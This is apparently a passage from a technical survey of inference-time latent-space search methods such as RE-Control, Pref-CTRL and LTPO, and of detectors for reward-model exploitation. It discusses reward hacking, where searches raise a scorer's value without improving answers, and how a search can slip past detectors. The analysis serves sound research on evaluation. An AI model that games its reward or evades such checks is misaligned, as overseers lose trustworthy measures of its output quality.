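Suppose the pre-logit in the goldfish example is z = (2, 1, 5). The output layer uses the first number as the logit for "bold" and the second as the logit for "cold", gives "old" a logit of 0, and ignores the third. If w = (0, 0, 3), then V is 15. An edit with η = 0.5 adds (0, 0, 1.5) and raises V to 19.5. The logits are still 2, 1 and 0, so the policy is just as likely to write "bold" as before.

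Real output layers rarely have a direction that leaves every logit unchanged, because they compute many more logits than the pre-logit has dimensions. Most edits therefore change the logits a little. If w = (0.2, 0.4, 3), the same η raises V by 4.6 and changes the logits to 2.1, 1.2 and 0. The probability of "bold" falls from 67% to 65%, and greedy decoding still picks it. In AISP's early rounds, about 90% of positions likewise kept their top token, although those edits were not aimed at a value function.

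*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the KL divergence caused by a small edit is roughly half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original token probabilities. For the edit above, this comes to 0.0016 nats. An equally long edit that swaps "bold" for "cold" gives about 0.47 nats, nearly 300 times as much. An edit that adds the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

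Their search uses this formula as its penalty, so the penalty depends on an edit's effect on the words rather than on the edit's length. This suits their scorer, which reads text. With a scorer that reads hidden states, the same penalty would barely limit edits that raise the score without changing the words. A penalty on the edit's length, like AISP's, would at least limit them.

### RE-Control and Pref-CTRL

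RE-Control, which Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, edits the policy's hidden states during generation to raise the output of a learned value function. The value function predicts, from the current hidden state, the reward the finished answer will get. It was trained on recorded states, answers and rewards, which Kanai and colleagues say came from 349,000 SHP prompts. The target for the last state is the reward model's score, and the target for each earlier state is the value function's own estimate for the next state.

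At each token, the program starts with an edit u of zero and repeats

u ← u + α · ∇V(s + u)

where s is the policy's state and α is the step size. It adds the result to the pre-logit and also to the hidden states that the policy uses for later tokens.

The value function learned from hidden states the unedited policy produced, but the search uses it to score edited states. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, ran RE-Control with 100 steps and a step size of 0.5 or 1. On the linear value function above, 100 steps of 0.5 would raise V by 460. RE-Control's value function is a small three-layer network, so its gains would differ, but its training doesn't constrain its values that far from the states it learned from.

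Pref-CTRL keeps this search but trains the value function differently. A margin loss, using the Bradley–Terry formula, trains it to score the final state of a preferred answer above that of a rejected one. A second loss penalises the squared difference between its scores for the policy's own answer and for the preferred answer. All these states come from the unedited policy, so the new losses may improve how the value function ranks ordinary answers, but they do not train it on edited states.

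The researchers compared the two methods on 1,000 prompts from each dataset. UltraRM scored the finished answers, and judge models compared each answer with the human answer that raters had preferred. The table gives the average UltraRM score, followed by the share of comparisons that the method won according to GPT-5.1:

| Prompts and policy | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna 7B | −2.65, 53.5% | −2.45, 53.7% |
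| SHP, Hermes 3 8B | −2.30, 60.9% | −2.17, 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna 7B | −5.41, 73.3% | −5.29, 74.6% |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes 3 8B | −4.32, 73.1% | −4.27, 73.6% |

Pref-CTRL did better in every row, but only slightly. The paper marks even the rise from 53.5% to 53.7% as statistically significant, although two more wins in 1,000 could easily be chance. With a Llama judge, the gain in the same row was much larger, from 66.8% to 73.5%. On HH-RLHF with Hermes, judged by GPT-5.1, Pref-CTRL had a slightly higher win rate than Best-of-N (73.6% against 72.1%) and needed only one answer per prompt.

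Two further results suggest that the search can exploit the value function. With the margin loss alone, Vicuna's average UltraRM score on HH-RLHF rose from −5.41 to −5.36, but all three judges found the answers worse. Ashrafi and colleagues suspect reward hacking. When they varied the search settings for Hermes, UltraRM's scores peaked at about 100 steps and a step size of 0.5. Taking more or larger steps should raise the value function's estimate, but beyond this peak it lowered the reward that the estimate is supposed to predict. Scores fell only mildly near the peak, and the answers stayed about as relevant to the prompts as those from a fine-tuned model.

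RE-Control's results also depend heavily on the set-up. Vicuna averaged −2.65 on SHP here, compared with −5.67 when Kanai and colleagues ran the method with the same reward model. The poor scores in their comparison may therefore be weak evidence of how well reading hidden states works in general.

### LTPO: confidence as the reward

*Thinking on the Fly* describes LTPO (latent thought policy optimization), which needs no trained scorer. LTPO adds a few placeholder tokens to the prompt and searches over their embeddings. In each round, it adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, runs the policy once without generating text, and measures how confident the policy's predictions are at the placeholders. It then moves the embeddings in the direction of the noise, and moves them further if the confidence was higher. After up to 20 rounds, the policy writes one answer using the embeddings that produced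 the highest confidence.

Confidence at one position is

C = −(1/k) · Σ log P(v), summed over the k most probable tokens v

Suppose k is 10, a typical setting. If the top token has a probability of 99% and the next nine have 0.1% each, C is about 6.2. The score is high because the nine runners-up are improbable. If the ten tokens have 10% each, C is only 2.3. But C rises again when the probability spreads over many more tokens. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, C is 6.9, so a very uncertain policy scores higher than one that is 99% sure. The search can therefore raise its reward by making the predictions sharper or by spreading them over many more tokens.

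The program also scores only the placeholders, not the answer, so a change in the embeddings can raise the reward without changing the answer.

To find out whether the search helps, we can compare it with the same prompt and untouched placeholders. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Untouched placeholders | LTPO, one fixed setting | LTPO, tuned for each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.7% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
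| MATH-500 | 46.2% | 45.8% | 49.0% |
| ASDiv-Aug | 89.5% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

With one fixed setting, the search did slightly worse than untouched placeholders on the three larger tests and solved one more problem out of 30 on each of the two AIME tests. Tuned settings helped more. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the placeholders and the tuning rather than from higher confidence.

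The method is fast because it generates only one answer. The search took 1.9 seconds per problem on AIME 2024 and the whole procedure took 32 seconds, compared with about 15 minutes for LatentSeek.

When the policy is confidently wrong, LTPO rewards the error. In one example, the policy had to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The correct answer, 2220, had a confidence score of 4.8. The search selected a fluent solution that scored 6.4 but gave the answer 120, which contains a 1. *Thinking on the Fly* also proves that a small step towards higher confidence raises expected correctness only if the gradients of the two point in broadly the same direction. If the search starts near a peak of confidence where answers are usually wrong, it climbs to that peak. The theorem does not show how often this happens.

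### Scorers that only choose among candidates

If the policy generates its candidates first and the scorer only picks one, the scorer can read hidden states without a search editing them to raise the score. The scorer may still overrate some candidates, as in any Best-of-N selection, but their hidden states are the kind it was trained on.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained such a scorer for mathematics. It has about 2 million parameters and reads the policy's last-layer hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. The training data came from the policy's own solutions, 64 per problem, labelled right or wrong. The researchers compared it with EORM, a text-reading verifier with about 55 million parameters. Each scorer chose among eight ordinary samples:

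| Policy and test | EORM | HSRM | At least one of the eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 40.3% | 48.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 85.2% | 88.3% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 26.5% | 30.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 52.3% | 56.8% | 87.1% |

HSRM also matched or beat EORM in 15 of 16 tests with Qwen policies. On GSM8K, it nearly matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model that reads text, but it did worse than that model on harder problems, especially AIME. HSRM has about 3,500 times fewer parameters and uses roughly 100,000 times less computation per candidate.

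These results do not show that hidden states hold information that the text lacks. A small text reader that Li and Zhu trained from scratch on the same task ranked a right solution above a wrong one only 52% of the time, compared with 71% for HSRM. But the text reader had to learn language and mathematics from a few hundred problems, whereas HSRM starts from a large pretrained model's hidden states. The 7-billion-parameter reward model is a fairer test of what the text contains, and it did better on the hard problems. The best simple measure, such as the solution's length or total log-probability, also came within 2.4 points of HSRM in every Qwen test, though the researchers chose that measure separately for each test after seeing the results.

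*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), by Du, Dong and Ning, sounds like a search but also only selects. The policy, Huginn-3.5B, reasons in 32 steps of vectors and starts from random noise, so different starts give different chains. A classifier learns to predict from each chain whether the answer will be right. The program draws 20 chains and accepts each with probability

exp((r − r_max)/β)

where r is the classifier's score and r_max is the highest score among the 20. As β approaches zero, this becomes Best-of-N. The researchers keep β above zero because they expect pure Best-of-N to exploit the classifier's errors.

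Choosing answers with the classifier raised accuracy on GSM8K from 32.6% for a single chain to 38.5%, while taking the most common answer gave 33.3%. Scoring a chain took 0.08 seconds, compared with 39.5 seconds to generate it. On SVAMP, the classifier ranked a right chain above a wrong one about 99% of the time, but accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 53.8%. For 940 of the 1,000 problems, the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, so the choice could not affect accuracy. Much of the 99% must therefore reflect how well the classifier tells easy problems from hard ones. On the other 60 problems, it still picked a right answer for about 53, while a random choice would have done so for about 31. Du and colleagues did not compare the classifier with a reward model that reads text.

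LatentRM, which You et al. built to score latent reasoning, is the only one of the three scorers that its developers trained and tested on perturbed states. They made the chains with dropout or Gaussian noise, and estimated the quality of each step by finishing the chain from there several times and counting the correct answers. Choosing among eight chains with LatentRM gave 35.4% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 33.6% for picking the most common answer. A reward model that reads text cannot score these chains because they contain no words.

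This shows that a scorer can learn to handle random perturbations, but a search for higher scores produces perturbations aimed at raising the score. In 4,096 dimensions, random noise of length 1 typically moves the state about 1/64 as far along w as an edit of length 1 aimed along w. The closest test of such a search was a beam search that used LatentRM's scores to choose which unfinished chains to continue. It did about as well as Best-of-N on two datasets and worse on GSM-Hard, perhaps because unreliable early scores led it to drop good chains.

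### Scoring the text again with the unedited policy

One remedy is to re-encode each candidate. The program discards the edited states and runs the prompt and finished text through the unedited policy. The scorer then reads the new states. For an ordinary sample, these match the states computed during generation, apart from rounding, so the scorer needs no retraining.

The score now depends only on the prompt and the text, so edits that leave the words unchanged can no longer raise it. In the three-dimensional example, V returns from 19.5 to 15 because the word is still "bold". Another candidate with different words and a re-encoded score of 16 would now win, as it should.

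Re-encoding takes one pass through the policy, which is much faster than generating the text because the policy can process all the tokens at once. AISP would not need this pass, because a scorer could read the pre-logits before the program adds the noise. RE-Control, GradCuit and LTPO need it because their edits affect the states at later tokens.

Re-encoding requires the search to write out the text before scoring it, so LTPO would lose most of its speed. RE-Control could not follow the gradient of the new score, because choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient. It could still use re-encoding to choose among finished answers, but the old score would already have shaped them.

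Re-encoding also does not fix the weaknesses of scorers that judge text. Such a scorer may still misjudge garbled openings such as "Let we multiply". Catching them takes other tools, such as anomaly scores on a reward model's internal features. Re-encoding would not reliably have caught the answer of 120 either, because that solution was fluent and the policy's confidence may be just as high when it processes the written text. For models that reason in vectors, re-encoding only the written answer would discard the reasoning that the scorer is supposed to judge.

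Scoring each candidate from both its hidden states and its re-encoded text would also show how much of a search's gain remains in the text. If RE-Control raises an answer's value from 2 to 9 but the re-encoded text scores only 3, the text accounts for one of the seven points. Ashrafi and colleagues report UltraRM's scores for the finished answers but not the value function's scores before and after editing, so the size of this gap in practice is unknown.

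## Can candidates the reward model cannot judge be detected?

If a program could recognise the candidates that a reward model cannot judge, it could discard them or send them to a better scorer. Some detectors measure how unusual a text is for the policy or for the reward model. Others check whether several reward models agree, or look inside one reward model for signs of a mistake. Researchers have tested these detectors on ordinary samples, on answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning, and on deliberately edited answers. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on latent-search output, so we can only infer how well they would work there.

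### Surprising words

The simplest detector runs the finished text through the unmodified policy and looks for improbable words. Peaks in surprisal are more useful than the average, which can hide a few very improbable words. Suppose LatentSeek produces "Let we multiply", and the policy gives "we" a probability of one in 10,000 after "Let". The word's surprisal of 9.2 nats stands out on its own but adds only about 0.03 nats to the average over a 300-token solution.

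Ordinary samples also contain surprising words, and longer ones contain more, so a developer would need to record the highest surprisal in each of many ordinary answers of similar length and flag a candidate only if its peak exceeds, say, 99% of theirs. A candidate can still stay under this threshold if the search spreads its changes over a dozen moderately unlikely words. Counting such words, or averaging surprisal over windows of five or ten tokens, would catch some of these cases.

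A bigger weakness is that surprisal measures how unfamiliar text is to the policy, while the reward model's reliability depends on its own training data. A fluent falsehood can consist entirely of words that are likely under the policy, and so can most of a repetition loop.

### Caution

*From Curiosity to Caution* describes a detector that measures how unfamiliar a candidate is to the reward model. In one reinforcement learning technique, a program exploring a game earns a bonus for reaching situations where a small network makes bad predictions, since these situations are probably new. The paper's method, caution, turns this bonus into a penalty.

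The small network, called the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's hidden state at its tenth layer. It trains on answers that the policy wrote to GSM8K training problems and needs no labels showing which are right. It should then be accurate on typical answers and less accurate on unusual ones, so its error can serve as the penalty:

α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

cautious score = r(x, y) − λ·α(x, y)

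Here x is the prompt, y the answer, T the reward model's hidden state, P the prediction, and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose an ordinary goldfish poem has a reward of 1.0 and an error of 0.2, while an odd poem has a reward of 2.0 and an error of 3.0. With λ at 0.5, their cautious scores are 0.9 and 0.5, so the ordinary poem ranks higher.

In the experiments, Llama 3.2 3B wrote up to 512 ordinary samples per problem. The reward model was OASST, with which Best-of-N had also lost accuracy in Huang and colleagues' tests. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, most of them not mathematical. These are the accuracies at N = 512:

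| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty to the reward raised accuracy by almost 10 points, but the penalty alone did nearly as well, so the reward contributed less than a point. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward to the penalty halved the accuracy that the penalty reached alone. Selection by reward alone had peaked at 17.3% with fewer samples before it fell to 1.7%, which means that the highest scores went almost entirely to wrong answers. A detector can't make up for a reward model this bad, and a developer would do better to leave the reward model out.

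The penalty may also have caught a fairly trivial fault, a missing answer marker. The prompt instructed the policy to give its final number after a row of hash signs, but the policy did not do this in the three examples that the paper prints of wrong answers with high rewards. One of them ranked first of 1,000 answers by reward and 996th after the penalty. The predictor had trained mostly on answers in the right format, so an answer without the marker would be unlike most of its training data. A one-line filter that rejects such answers might have achieved much of the gain, but the paper doesn't compare caution with one.

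More accurate predictors were worse at detecting these candidates. The larger predictors had about half the error of the smaller ones, but final accuracy on GSM8K was 78–80% with the larger predictors, compared with 81–82% with the smaller ones. This is probably because a powerful predictor also reproduces the hidden states of unusual answers. The choice of target mattered more than the size of the predictor. When the target was the output of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden states, final accuracy never exceeded 74.9%.

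### Distance in a compressed space

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change the reward model itself so that bad answers stand out. Their model, InfoRM, compresses its hidden state into a smaller vector before computing the score. Training favours compressed vectors that predict the raters' preferences and penalises them for keeping other information about the text. A new answer's distance from ordinary ones is then

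D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where s is the answer's compressed vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these vectors over answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as large if ordinary answers rarely vary in that direction.

For example, suppose the vectors have two dimensions, and ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. An answer 2 units from the mean has a distance D of 1 if it lies along the first dimension and 4 if along the second. If ordinary answers follow a Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which for two dimensions exceeds 9.2 only 1% of the time. A detector with a 1% threshold would accept the first answer (D² = 1) and flag the second (D² = 16).

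Miao and colleagues trained four policies with reinforcement learning and used GPT-4 to label the answers that exploited the reward model. Across 15 datasets, these answers were much further from ordinary answers than the rest were. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply when exploitation began. Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate the exploiting answers from the others.

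The tests are better evidence about obvious faults than subtle ones, because GPT-4 looked for excessive caution, irrelevance, wordiness and repetition. A fluent answer with an invented fact might be neither labelled nor flagged. AISP's faults are also probably milder and closer to ordinary text than the blatant ones that long reinforcement learning tends to produce.

The method doesn't carry over to ordinary reward models either. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's hidden states did not reliably indicate exploitation. UltraRM and Eurus, which scored AISP's texts, have no such compressed layer, so a developer who wanted this detector would have to train a new reward model.

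### Disagreement among reward models

Disagreement among separately trained reward models can also reveal an answer that their training data did not cover. With K models, the usual measure is the standard deviation of their scores:

u = √( Σₖ (rₖ − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

Suppose three reward models give a plain goldfish poem scores of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and a strange one 1, 3 and 5. The strange poem has the higher mean, 3.0 against 2.0, but its u is 2.0 and the plain poem's is 0.2. If the program subtracts u from the mean, the plain poem scores higher, 1.8 against 1.0.

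Now suppose all three models overrate exclamation marks by 3 points. Adding exclamation marks to the plain poem raises its scores to 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2. Its u is still 0.2, so the penalty does not offset the increase. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes disagreement as "blind to an error shared by all judges".

More models do not solve this. Let each model's error be the sum of a shared part with standard deviation σ_c and a separate part with standard deviation σ_d. If the separate parts are independent, the error of the average score has a standard deviation of

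√(σ_c² + σ_d² / K)

When both values are 1, this is 1.15 for three models and 1.005 for a hundred. Adding more models never brings it below 1, and u estimates only σ_d.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained policies against an ensemble of reward models and found shared errors of this kind. One output format rose to about half of all answers, both under the ensemble and under three of its members used individually. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data had that format, and it was equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the raters had given the models no reason to favour it. Answers also doubled in length under the ensemble. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, earlier experiments found that ensembles help most when their members already differ before they learn from preferences. Members that start from the same language model may share its biases.

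Reward models can also disagree more about answers that are closer to their training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a policy at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly training held it near its starting point. The more conservative the policy, the closer its answers were to the centre of the reward models' training data, but the more the three reward models disagreed about them, with average disagreement rising from 1.80 to 2.09. This is weak evidence, because three numbers fall into any given order one time in six by chance, and the paper's explanation assumes that the answers moved away from the training data, which its measurements contradict. Still, there is no reason to expect disagreement and distance to rise together, since an answer can be close to the average training answer and still raise a question that the training comparisons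 did not settle.

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) trains a reward model that reads two answers together and predicts the difference in their rewards. Its last layer also gives an uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data. This takes one pass per pair instead of one per ensemble member, and the title suggests sending uncertain cases to a strong LLM judge. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty and found that the best one varied from case to case. By design, it did not train policies against the scores, so the comparison does not show which estimate would remain reliable during a search.

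### Sparse features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks inside one reward model for signs that a harmless edit has reversed its preference. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few of its 16,384 features. For each pair of answers, the method averages the feature values over each answer's tokens and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. A small classifier then uses these differences to predict whether an edit to the pair has flipped the model's preference.

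The researchers made such pairs by having GPT-4o paraphrase the words to which the score was most sensitive, or by appending a phrase such as a warning that the answer may be harmful. They then tried the same classifier on paraphrases by a different model, Claude, and on new phrases. These are its accuracies for a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters on pairs from HH-RLHF:

| Edit | Raw hidden states | Sparse features | Sparse features, new kind of edit |
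|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50.9% | 94.6% | 72.5% |
| Appended phrase | 68.9% | 93.9% | 83.1% |

With raw hidden states, the classifier barely did better than chance on paraphrases. Sparse features helped a lot, but some of the 94.6% probably reflects GPT-4o's style. The classifier had to separate edited pairs from unedited ones, so it could succeed by recognising GPT-4o's wording, whether or not the edit had fooled the reward model. The drop to 72.5% with Claude fits this explanation.

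The drop for new phrases is less serious, because the classifier still ranked an edited pair above an unedited one 97.5% of the time, compared with 98.4% before. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from a threshold that didn't suit the new pairs, which a developer could reset with a few examples.

Detecting a flipped preference was much easier than correcting it. The researchers also trained a small add-on to adjust the reward using the sparse features. It restored the right preference for 81.3% of pairs with appended phrases but only 20.5% of paraphrased pairs.

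To use this detector on a latent-space search, a developer would need examples of searched answers that the reward model ranks wrongly. AISP's answers to GSM8K could supply them. The training data should also include searched answers that the reward model ranks correctly, or the classifier might learn to flag every searched answer.

### What the search program knows

The search program can also easily record the size of the perturbation that produced each text, but this size is less informative than it sounds. In AISP's first round with Llama 3 8B, the noise for one text consists of about 524,000 random numbers. With σ² at 0.5, the noise has a total length of about 512, which varies between texts by only about 0.5, so a sensible poem and an absurd one will have practically the same perturbation size. In LatentSeek and GradCuit, the size mostly reflects the number of updates. That number can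 be useful, because many updates mean that the scorer rejected many earlier answers and the problem is probably hard.

The number of flipped tokens is a more relevant measure, and it would be better still to add up how far each chosen token's logit fell below the top one in the unmodified policy. In the goldfish example, replacing "bold" with "cold" adds 1 nat to this total, replacing it with "old" adds 2, and replacing it with a word a million times less likely than "bold" adds 13.8. With greedy decoding, anyone who has the policy, the prompt and the text can compute the total, so it is another form of the surprisal check.

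AISP's program, unlike an outsider, can compute how much more likely its final mean vectors make a particular text. This ratio separates texts that depended heavily on the search from those the policy might well have written anyway. A high ratio doesn't prove a fault, because the search may have found a good poem. No published experiment seems to have checked whether any of these signals predicts a reward model's errors.

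### One missed candidate can win

Suppose 20 of 1,000 goldfish poems are bad, and a detector catches 95% of bad poems and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It discards 19 bad poems and 49 good ones, leaving 1 bad poem and 931 good ones.

The detector classified 950 of the 1,000 poems correctly, an accuracy of 95%. A detector that flags nothing would classify 980 correctly. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure here, because it gives a higher score to a useless detector.

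The remaining bad poem matters only if it has the top score. Suppose the good and bad poems have the same score distributions as the typical and odd poems in the earlier example of overoptimisation. With all 20 bad poems in the pool, one of them wins about 98% of the time. If the detector leaves one at random, that poem wins only about 18% of the time. But the detector's misses may not be random. If it tends to miss polished, persuasive poems, and the reward model overrates the same poems, the remaining poem could be the one that would have won anyway.

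Discarding the 49 good poems hardly matters if the false alarms are random. The best of 931 typical poems scores only about 0.02 standard deviations lower than the best of 980. Even discarding half the good poems would lower the best score by about 0.2 standard deviations. A developer with many candidates can therefore use a much stricter threshold than one chosen for average accuracy.

A more useful test would report the true quality of the winner, or the share of bad candidates the detector catches among the ten with the highest rewards. The experiments on caution did measure the winner's accuracy. The 94.6% for sparse features is an average over edited and unedited pairs, so it gives little idea of how often a search would still return a bad answer.

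### Good answers can be unusual too

False alarms become expensive if they fall on the best answers, and there is evidence that unusual answers are sometimes the ones worth finding. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, give unusual answers a bonus. From a large pool of ordinary samples, their program repeatedly picks the answer that differs most from those it has already picked. It measures the difference with

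novelty(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

Here h is the average of the policy's last-layer hidden states over the answer, the hⱼ are the same averages for the answers already picked, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. The formula is almost the same as the squared Mahalanobis distance, but Miao and colleagues penalise high values, while Tuyls and colleagues seek them.

An exact checker then tested the selected answers one by one. Its efficiency reflects how many answers it has to test before it finds a right one. With Qwen2.5 14B, picking unusual answers improved this efficiency by more than 50% on four of the five sets of problems, and the benefit was largest on hard questions. The researchers also trained a policy with a novelty bonus. On AIME 2024, 80 attempts by this policy solved as many problems as 256 attempts by one trained without the bonus. On another set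 of math problems, its answers tended to be less probable under the original policy, so filtering by policy likelihood would have worked against some of the gains.

Novelty gave weak policies no benefit or made them worse. The method also failed at higher sampling temperatures, which make improbable words more common. The researchers suspect that the answers became less coherent, so they looked novel without being correct. The same could happen with text from a latent-space search.

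The exact checker explains much of the apparent conflict. It rejects a wrong novel answer after one test, whereas a reward model may give that answer the top score. Seeking novelty therefore makes sense while a program is building its pool or when an exact checker makes the final choice, but penalizing novelty makes more sense when a reward model chooses.

Even then, the penalty can count against good answers, a problem that the theory behind caution leaves out. The paper's proof assumes that true quality depends only on features that vary among the predictor's training answers, so unusual features can mislead the reward model but never make an answer better. LatentSeek's correct solutions in garbled English are probably a counterexample in practice. If a stronger judge or a human is available, sending them the flagged candidates with high rewards would be better than discarding every flagged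 candidate.

### Searching past the detector

A detector that works well on a finished pool may fail once the search uses its output. If AISP used the cautious score, r − λα, instead of the reward in all 32 rounds, each round would move towards texts with both a high reward and a small prediction error. Some of these would be good, ordinary answers. Others would be bad answers that the reward model overrates and for which the prediction error happens to be small. The predictor is a neural network with its own flaws, and the search would have 1,024 attempts per prompt to find texts on which both it and the reward model fail.

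Disagreement between reward models can miss errors they all share. In *Helping or Herding?*, training policies against the average of several reward models removed much of the benefit of exploiting errors in just one, but the policies still learned the format and length that all of the models overrated.

There is also evidence that adding a detector to the reward helps. Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from InfoRM's reward during reinforcement learning. For Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers in 39.2% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts, and preferred those of a policy trained without the penalty in 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were much closer, at 28.2% and 24.2%. The share of flagged answers also fell, but this is weaker evidence than GPT-4's preferences, which were not used in training, because the penalty trained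 the policy to lower the measure used for flagging.

A developer could use the same separation in a latent-space search by putting one detector in the search objective and keeping a different one for the finished candidates. If the first detector's penalty falls from round to round while the second flags more and more texts, the search has probably begun to exploit the first, and the program should return a candidate from an earlier round. The second detector must not miss the same texts as the first. Two predictors trained on the same reward model's hidden states would probably miss many of the same answers. A surprisal check and an ensemble of unrelated reward models have less in common. If the developer tries many search settings and keeps whichever passes the second detector most often, that detector gradually becomes part of the objective too.
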